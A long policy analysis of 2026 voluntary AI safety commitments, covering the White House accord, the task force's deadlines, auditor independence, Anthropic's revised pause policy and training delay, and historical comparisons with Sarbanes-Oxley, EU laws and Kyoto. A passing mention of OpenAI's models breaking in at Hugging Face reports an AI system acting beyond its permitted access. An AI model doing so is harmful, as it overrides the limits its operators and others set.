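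Signing cost the companies little. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies already took some of the measures in some form or had promised them before. Even someone who thinks AI risk is low can support a measure that adds almost no cost. Amodei and David Sacks, the White House adviser who had fought the testing order in May, both welcomed the accord, although they disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

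Companies that break the promises still face some legal risk. American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a company that advertised audits it never commissioned could be sued. Accidents can also lead to claims unrelated to the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

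### Who signed

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the whole of the EU's Code of Practice, were not among them, though this doesn't prove that they refused.

Meta's signature is the most revealing because the company had rejected the Code a year earlier. Both texts call for outside evaluation and board oversight, but the Code also sets deadlines, and its signatories answer to a regulator that can fine them. Meta accepted similar measures once they came without that legal exposure.

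That fits the view that Meta refused the Code partly because of its cost, but there are other explanations. By September 2026 Meta had an accident of its own to account for, and a company may find it harder to refuse the president of its own country than the European Commission. Zuckerberg also presented the accord as a beginning, telling reporters, "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do."

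### The task force and the December deadlines

In early October Trump, who had ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", set up the Super Intelligence Force to carry the work forward. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). That period ends on 12 February 2027.

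The task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The White House said it had discussed no new laws or rules, but the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Such reports were not part of the accord, so within weeks of the signing the government was asking more of the companies than the accord required.

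On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the first dates. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) lists the dates given in a White House statement.

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
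| Announce a plan and schedule for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The commitments became more specific, yet all six companies accepted the dates and none withdrew, which makes this case a modest counterexample to the pattern in the others. But the dates apply to the cheapest part of each task. A company must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but it has no deadline for finishing an audit. It must publish a timetable for its safety controls, but the timetable can be long. The accord still has no penalties, and the companies have yet to define the "critical areas" their controls should monitor, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). A harder test will come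 if the task force asks for a completed audit by a fixed day, or for a release to be delayed when an audit finds a serious fault.

### Who audits the auditors

The accord requires the external auditor to be independent but doesn't define independence. Each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. American financial auditing has the same problem, but there a public oversight board inspects the firms that audit listed companies, while the accord doesn't provide for any inspection of the AI auditors.

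The auditor's task is also narrow. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer builds a filter to stop half of all requests for help with a cyberattack, and the auditor finds that it stops half, the filter passes. The auditor could fail it only by applying an outside standard for how much it should stop.

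The order of the deadlines makes this worse, at least at first. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to set minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor who starts work in early January may have no standards to audit against. Companies could use that month to have the auditors help write the standards, but the auditors would then be checking their own work.

One possible remedy is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets rules for its members and checks that they follow them. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let AI companies create one for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such a body, FINRA, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, supervises it and can overrule it. Without a similar supervisor, an AI body would leave open the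 question of who checks the body itself. Faisal reports that, for now, the task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group.

### The case for voluntary terms

Supporters of the accord can argue that a voluntary text is quicker to agree on and that legislators can turn it into law once people know what works. The accord allows for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) judged the accord a positive step in many ways, though one that left questions unanswered.

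The accord's first deadline came about three months after it was signed. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect about as quickly, in January 2026. But an accord can be signed faster than a federal bill can pass, because only six executives and a president have to agree, while the bill needs a committee, both chambers of Congress and usually 60 votes in the Senate. The accord could also bring in outside auditors a year before Illinois's law requires them.

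The safety frameworks promised in Seoul are a precedent for turning a voluntary promise into law. The big developers were already publishing them when California made them compulsory, so the law added little to their costs, and New York and Illinois could copy it. A voluntary period can therefore reduce opposition to a later law by spreading the work of complying over time.

But California's legislature wanted a law, while President Trump opposes a federal one. On the day of the signing, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. As long as he opposes legislation, the accord may reduce the pressure for a law without leading to one. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of accidents would grow as models improved. The accord also applies only to the six developers that signed it,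 and the next to build a dangerous model might not be among them.

### A company that asks for binding rules

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg*, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry has gotten its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Here the charge is that a leading company wants rules that would hold back its competitors.

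Even if companies resist rules because of the cost, one of them may have reason to ask for expensive rules, depending on which cost matters most to it. A company loses much less by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. The figures below, in arbitrary units, describe an imaginary company that takes AI risk seriously.

| | Benefit from lower risk | Direct cost of waiting | Business lost to rivals | Total |
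|---|---|---|---|---|
| It waits alone | 5 | −10 | −30 | −35 |
| A law makes everyone wait | 20 | −10 | 0 | +10 |

This company would refuse to wait voluntarily but would lobby for a law that made it wait, which is consistent with caring about cost. A company that thought the risk was small, and put the two benefits at 1 and 4, would lose 39 by waiting alone and 6 under the law, so it would oppose both. A company's position therefore depends on both cost and its beliefs about risk. Its support for a binding rule is evidence only against the simpler theory that companies oppose rules in proportion to their direct compliance costs.

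Anthropic would also be expected to support such a law under the capture theory, so its support alone doesn't favor either explanation. Sacks has a point about some of the terms. Risk assessments and resident evaluators have fixed costs, which are easy to bear for a company whose leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The burden on smaller rivals would depend on the law's threshold, and a revenue test like California's would exempt most of those rivals.

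The compulsory wait fits the charge less well. It would apply to whoever had just built a much stronger model, most likely one of the leaders, Anthropic included. Followers could use the time to catch up. A leader trying to protect its position would more naturally ask for a rule it already satisfied. Anthropic has also postponed one of its own training runs, which is hard to explain as an attempt to hold others back. OpenAI accepted a delay too, halting the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, as Rugaber and colleagues reported.

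The other leaders may not have agreed to the same thing. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed a slower pace in September, when the proposal did not specify a number of days. If they support a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, they will have shown that agreement can hold once the delay is specified, as long as it applies to everyone. If they ask for two weeks, they will repeat what some companies did in May over the testing window.

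### Congress after the midterms

Cruz had said a markup could come only in the lame-duck session, between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January. In early December lawmakers were considering stricter export controls on AI chips as part of the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). Huang, one of the accord's signatories, had just faced the Senate Banking Committee over chips reaching China. The six companies' commitments on model safety remained voluntary.

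Some members of Congress want much stricter limits than Cruz and Klobuchar were discussing. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Casar's narrower ban and Amodei's compulsory wait address the same danger, but Amodei would let the work continue after two or three months.

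Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The task force's 120 days run out about six weeks later.

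## Companies' own safety commitments

AI companies have also retreated from voluntary safety promises. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to publish safety rules for their most capable models, and most of the big ones did. Promises that could stop a company from training or releasing a model have fared worse. The best known was Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, which it dropped in February 2026. Nine months later, it delayed a training run by at least six weeks anyway.

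### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024 but had no power to enforce them. The official text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, by 10 February 2025. The framework had to set out the company's thresholds for intolerable risk and its plans for staying below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model that it couldn't keep below its thresholds.

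Companies could meet most of their safety commitments by writing a document. The expensive commitment was to hold back a model, but a company that chose its own thresholds had some control over whether it would ever have to do so.

There was already reason to doubt such promises. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

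### Who delivered

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the 16 companies when the deadline passed. It reported in a press release (EIN Presswire, 2025) that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the pledge.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, checked only whether each company had a framework. Four more companies had joined by then, bringing the total to 20, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 with a published framework. Its companion page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named the other eight.

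| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| A related document | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| Neither | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The two results are compatible because METR counts even vague frameworks, which can still fall short of the pledge. Mistral has since signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it must now send a framework to the AI Office, even if it doesn't publish it.

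xAI published a draft on the day of the deadline. The draft applied only to future models that the company wasn't yet developing, and xAI said it would finish a revised version within three months. It missed that date, 10 May 2025, and published the final version on 20 August. Expense is an unlikely reason for the delay, since a few people can write such a document and xAI was spending billions on computing. More probably nobody there treated it as urgent, and missing the date brought no penalty.

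Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its first safety document about the model, a short model card, until about three weeks later. The company had described the March release as experimental. In an open letter that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Cost is a better explanation here, because a company that delays a model until its report is ready may fall weeks behind its rivals.

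### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies wrote exceptions into their frameworks that let them relax a safeguard if a rival released a comparable model without it. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google's February 2025 framework included a broader condition, under which its adoption of the whole set of measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

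A filter that stops nine in ten requests for help with a biological weapon illustrates the reasoning behind such clauses. As long as no other model can give that help, the filter prevents most of the harm the model could do. Once a rival sells an equally capable model with no filter, anyone the first company refuses can go there instead. The filter then prevents very little harm, but it still blocks some legitimate biologists, who may now take their business to the rival. The company has less reason to keep the filter, even though its view of AI risk is the same.

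An exception for what rivals do gives the least careful developer influence over every company's safeguards. If one company relaxes its filter because of a careless rival, a third can point to both of them to justify doing the same. The company that wants to save money also decides whether the rival's model is comparable. OpenAI's conditions limit this somewhat, and publishing the exception at least lets outsiders see what would trigger it. But the Seoul commitments contain no such exception, so a company could fully follow its own framework and still break them.

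### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Under the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safety procedures. Later versions added a clause for cases where a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

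Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the company's plans for itself from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now produces a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, and the policy sets rules for when outsiders review them. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Time magazine reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

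Before the revision, Anthropic had to stop when its safeguards weren't ready, unless a rival's recklessness excused it, but now it may continue unless its own leaders reach both of those conclusions. A company that is ahead loses less by waiting than one that is level with its rivals, so the remaining promise applies when it is easiest to keep.

Anthropic said the industry hadn't reached the consensus on risk that the company had hoped for. It also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor described the old policy as a binary trigger and the new one as more flexible.

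The argument about rivals is serious, but most of it already applied in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. By 2026 it was clearer how much pausing would hurt, with several companies a few months apart.

The newsletter writer Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought the change broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI lab's safety commitments were worth anything.

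In October Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, also charged that Anthropic had written a second, weaker document, its "frontier compliance framework", which contained nothing binding about models the company uses only internally (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law, which gives a company a reason to put its modest promises in that enforceable document and its ambitious ones elsewhere. Anthropic's Dario Amodei defended both the second framework and the new policy as necessary for flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strict filters on biological questions and its support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular.

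The February change meets two of the three conditions for a breakdown, because Anthropic had given written support for a pause and then withdrew it. The third condition, a text or official plan that makes the cost specific, is met only loosely, if at all. No regulator had set a date or a fine, and it was competition that made the promise costly to keep. Support can therefore weaken without any government demand, and hostility to regulation can't fully explain the other cases.

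### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to be the first to build it, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center specifically cited the loss of the unilateral pause in its announcement. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

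The signatories included Max Tegmark, who has long campaigned about AI's danger to humanity, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They could agree on the text partly because signing it placed no heavy burden on them. It didn't propose a pause, a law or a testing period, any of which would surely have divided them. A few signatories work for other AI companies, which may benefit if Anthropic's reputation suffers.

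Anthropic and its critics disagree most about whether the world is safer with a careful company leading the field. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". In the November essay with his proposals for a law, he argued that a leading company can pull others towards good practice because job candidates and customers reward it for behaving responsibly.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong used hypothetical numbers to make the case for staying in the race. In the example, things have an 80% chance of going well if the careful company wins and a 60% chance if someone else does. If the careful company alone stops, it lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

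The calculation holds if the two percentages are right, but every developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can make the same calculation, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The spread of safety frameworks since 2023 supports Amodei's belief that companies copy one another. But they mostly copied the document, and Anthropic itself gave up the automatic pause.

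### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on its successors, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

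Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, put both measures into their model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the pretraining delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters thought the true figure was slightly higher. The table compares this with their estimates for a waiting period that companies would apply to every new model.

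| Measure | Median postponement |
|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks, once | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; of nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months |

Six weeks of waiting thus causes a delay of two or three days, because Anthropic's staff can still run experiments and improve their methods in the meantime. The model they start in January should therefore be better than the one they would have started in November. The waiting period has more effect because it keeps each new model out of the research, and the lost time accumulates from one model to the next. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI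 by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

These estimates also help show how far the delay set Anthropic back. If the company loses only a few days of progress, it probably loses much less of its lead than a six-week delay would suggest. Investors weren't alarmed by the announcement, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although other news may have moved them. The delay could also have a lasting benefit, since any work Anthropic does in those six weeks to make its weights harder to steal will still protect them after training resumes.

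A company acting alone seems willing to bear a burden when it can choose when to start and stop. Anthropic's old promise to pause gave it neither choice, since its models' abilities would have determined when the pause began and the pause would have lasted until the safeguards were ready. OpenAI has also paused training on its own. Sam Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

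Many of the people who build these models doubt that such decisions are enough. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the whole field. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

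Anthropic's delay would be hard to verify from outside. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the company might just have finished pretraining other models and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Rivals deciding whether to match the delay would have to assume the same.

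## Earlier rules that lost support when they took effect

Broad support for rules outside AI has also shrunk once companies or governments learned what the rules would cost them. American accounting law, EU environmental law and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change fit this pattern to different degrees. Support for the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, grew instead.

### Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

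After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002 by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Coates, 2025) attributes the near-unanimity to a decade of worsening accounts and audits, when auditors answered mainly to "largely toothless" bodies run by their own profession.

Section 404 of the Act covers internal controls, the routines that prevent theft and accounting errors, such as requiring two people to sign for a large payment. Managers of listed companies must report every year on whether their controls work. The company's outside auditor must then test the controls and give its own opinion, called an attestation.

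*SOX after Ten Years*, a review of more than 120 studies (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), points out that American law had required listed companies to have adequate financial controls since 1977. Section 404 of the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act also required proof that the controls worked. Congress left the details of the auditor's test to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which didn't adopt a standard until 2004, so legislators voted without knowing how much work the law would require.

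The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, estimated in 2003 that its rule on the managers' report would cost $1.24 billion a year, or $91,000 per company. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2003), a review by Congress's audit agency, reported that the assumptions behind that figure included about 3.8 million hours of staff time, or roughly 280 hours per company.

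Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, asked companies what they expected to pay to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOx) and later what they had paid. Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* gives the averages.

| First-year cost per company | Forecast in January 2004 | Forecast in July 2004 | Reported in March 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
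| Internal staff | $0.61 million | $1.28 million | $1.34 million |
| Outside help other than attestation | $0.73 million | $1.04 million | $1.72 million |
| Auditor's attestation | $0.59 million | $0.82 million | $1.30 million |
| Total | $1.94 million | $3.14 million | $4.36 million |

The 217 companies in the final survey paid 39% more than companies had predicted eight months earlier, eWeek reported, and more than twice the January forecast. Businesses had also underestimated the cost, even though they had good reason to expect a high one.

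Critics in Congress compared the surveyed cost of $4.36 million with the SEC's estimate of $91,000 and accused the SEC of being wrong by a factor of 48. Coates and Srinivasan object that the SEC had explicitly left out the attestation fee because it had no basis for estimating it. Without the attestation, the surveyed cost was still about $3.05 million, or 34 times the estimate. Part of that gap arises because the SEC averaged over all listed companies, while the first to comply had at least $75 million of shares in public hands. But differences in size probably don't explain all of it, and the SEC later acknowledged that people generally viewed the cost as "unexpectedly high".

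### How Congress and the SEC narrowed section 404

Small companies had the strongest complaint. Companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth over $1 billion, according to figures from Congress's auditors in Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*.

The SEC first postponed the rule for everyone, in its notice *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, and then kept postponing it for small companies. In July 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from the attestation, which they had never had to provide. Their managers must still report on the controls.

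In 2007 the oversight board made testing cheaper for larger companies by letting auditors concentrate on the controls that mattered most and rely more on other people's work. Most companies in a later SEC survey said the reforms had cut their costs by 25% or more a year. InvestmentNews' *Corporations spend less on Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) gives the average cost reported to Financial Executives International for 2007 as $1.7 million, though different companies answer each year, which limits comparison with earlier figures. Costs fell partly because companies and auditors had gained experience and had already paid to document the controls for the first time.

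Legislators and regulators kept widening the exemption after costs had fallen. In 2011 SEC staff studied companies with $75 million to $250 million of public shares and found no evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection, Claims Journal (2011) reported. A year later Congress still exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with under $100 million in revenue and less than $700 million of public shares, a change meant for businesses, such as biotechnology firms, that spend years developing a product before selling anything.

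In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require the attestation only from companies whose publicly held shares have been worth at least $2 billion for two years running, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). The SEC estimates that 26.7% of companies would be newly exempt, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Based on figures in Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*, about 1,150 of some 6,000 companies would remain fully covered, but their shares make up 93.5% of the value of all publicly held shares.

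Section 404 meets the three conditions for a breakdown. Congress voted for it, the auditing standard and first invoices made its cost specific, and Congress narrowed it eight years after the vote, though by then many members were new. The initial shock over cost in 2005 doesn't fully explain the exemptions granted in 2012 and 2020. Coates and Srinivasan noticed that politicians kept attacking the Act after most finance executives had come to tolerate or mildly approve of it. They argue that audit fees are easy to count and the benefits much harder to estimate, so defenders of the Act rarely have a figure to set against the one its opponents can always quote.

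### What section 404 achieved

There is considerable evidence that the Act helped, but little of it is conclusive. Auditors gave 16.9% of companies an adverse opinion on their controls in 2005 and 2.4% in 2010, which suggests that companies fixed weaknesses they would have had to disclose. One study in Coates and Srinivasan's review found that auditors uncovered 24% of detected frauds after the Act, up from 6% before it. Restatements, which correct accounts a company has already published, rose sharply at first as auditors looked harder, and then fell.

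Company managers recognised these gains but didn't necessarily think they were worth the money. In a 2013 survey by Congress's auditors, 80% of companies said the attestation had improved their controls, but only 30% said it had raised investors' confidence in them. In an earlier SEC survey, 19% said the benefits of section 404 exceeded its costs after the 2007 reforms, and another 20% said the two were equal.

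The exemptions provide a rough test of what the attestation adds. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. The attestation often fails to warn investors of problems. In one study the report cites, auditors had criticised the controls in advance at only 34% of the companies whose accounts later proved unreliable. SEC figures for 2014 to 2016 show that 2.5% of exempt small companies made major restatements a year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that had to get the attestation. The rate was 4% at exempt newly listed companies, but young firms may make more mistakes anyway.

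Coates and Srinivasan reviewed ten years of research and could not say whether the Act had done more good than harm. The whole market had changed at once, after scandals that would have made investors and boards more careful even without a new law. The clearest comparison was between companies just above and just below the $75 million line. Among those companies, section 404 raised audit fees by 86%, but that result is weak evidence about the large companies for which Congress had mainly written the Act.

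### The EU's deforestation and sustainability laws

The EU passed three laws between 2022 and 2024 that required companies to investigate their supply chains or report on their effects on people and the environment. It then postponed all three before most of the companies they covered had to comply.

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive would have made about 50,000 companies publish detailed yearly reports. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive required very large companies to look for human-rights abuses and environmental damage among their suppliers and act on what they found. The Deforestation Regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, and many products made from them. A company must trace these goods to the plot of land they came from and verify that nobody cleared forest there after 2020.

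| Law | Parliament's vote to pass it | Later votes | Present scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability reporting | 525–60 (November 2022) | 531–69 to postpone (April 2025); 428–218 to narrow (December 2025) | Companies with over 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover |
| Due diligence | 374–235 (April 2024) | The same two votes | EU companies with over 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover, from July 2029 |
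| Deforestation | 552–44 (April 2023) | 546–97 (December 2024) and 405–242 (December 2025), each to postpone by a year | Firms of all sizes, with a much lighter procedure for small producers |

The reporting law fits the pattern best. Parliament postponed it by almost the same margin as it had passed it, and many of the votes came from the same political groups both times. The narrowing exempted most of the 50,000 companies. Support for the due diligence law had been weak from the start, and governments approved it in 2024 only after raising its size threshold. The European election that June also moved the Parliament to the right, so part of the later retreat reflects who was voting. That shift also complicated the case of the AI omnibus.

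Large companies originally had to comply with the Deforestation Regulation by the end of 2024 and small ones by June 2025, according to ESG News' *EU Commission Eases Compliance Rules Under New Supply Chain Deforestation Law*. The Commission proposed the first delay in October 2024, citing worries about readiness inside and outside the EU. It justified a further delay in 2025 partly on the grounds that its own computer system might not handle the number of declarations. Some of the trouble therefore came from the authorities' own preparations, as it did with the late technical standards for AI.

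The Commission also made the law cheaper to comply with. It let companies file declarations once a year instead of for every shipment and reuse existing ones. In May 2026 it estimated that its simplifications had cut the yearly cost by about 75%. ESG Today's *EU Commission Says Simplification of EUDR Deforestation Law will Cut Costs* puts the cost at €8.1 billion before the changes and €2.0 billion after, with most of the saving coming from the simpler procedure for small producers.

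The Commission's report, published by the Council of the EU, valued the benefits at about €7 billion a year, based largely on 208,000 hectares of forest that would stay standing. On these figures, the original law would have cost more than the benefits the Commission could put a monetary value on, while the simplified law costs less than a third of their value. If lighter paperwork lets through more produce from illegally cleared land, the benefits would shrink too, and the comparison would make the simplified law look better than it is. Still, it shows that a regulator can sometimes reduce the cost of a rule without giving up its main prohibition.

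The product list has changed less. The Commission's draft added soluble coffee and some palm oil derivatives, and removed leather and retreaded tyres, according to the EU Textiles Ecosystem Platform's *Commission publishes simplification review of EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026). The Commission adopted its measures on the list in July, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026).

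Ropes & Gray's *EU Deforestation Regulation Update* noted that the Commission didn't propose a third delay, though many companies had hoped for one. According to Bambridge-Sutton (2026), in *The EUDR is on the horizon*, most of the food industry supported the law by October 2026, including the chocolate makers Barry Callebaut and Ferrero, while the United States strongly opposed it. A company that has already paid to trace its cocoa has reason to want its competitors to do the same. Each delay reduces the value of that investment, so delays can lead companies that prepared early to defend a law.

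Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) reported that at the end of October the law was still due to apply on 30 December 2026. That date applies to large and medium companies and small timber businesses. Other small firms have until 30 June 2027, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Update on the EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR)* (2026).

### The Kyoto Protocol

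The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gases for industrialised countries. On 25 July 1997, while the protocol was still being negotiated, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited American emissions without setting limits for developing countries in the same period.

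The Kyoto Protocol required the United States to cut its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level by 2008–2012 and set no limits for developing countries. President Clinton's administration signed it in 1998 but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

The Senate's opposition to the Kyoto Protocol fits the pattern only in part. In 1992 the Senate had approved the UN's climate convention, under which rich countries would aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels, with no penalty for missing the goal. Senators could therefore support climate action in general while balking at a binding limit. But they announced their terms before the Protocol existed and never ratified it, so they were keeping to an earlier position rather than withdrawing support from a measure they had accepted. Their main condition also concerned competitors abroad, so their complaint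 was as much about who else had to pay as about the cost itself.

Nobody knew with any confidence how much the emissions cuts would cost, so senators could cite whichever forecast supported the position they already held. In 1998 Clinton's economic advisers estimated that permits to emit a ton of carbon would cost $14 to $23. The government's Energy Information Administration put the price as high as $348 if the country had to make the whole cut at home. The advisers' figure was so much lower mainly because they assumed that American companies could buy cheap reductions overseas.

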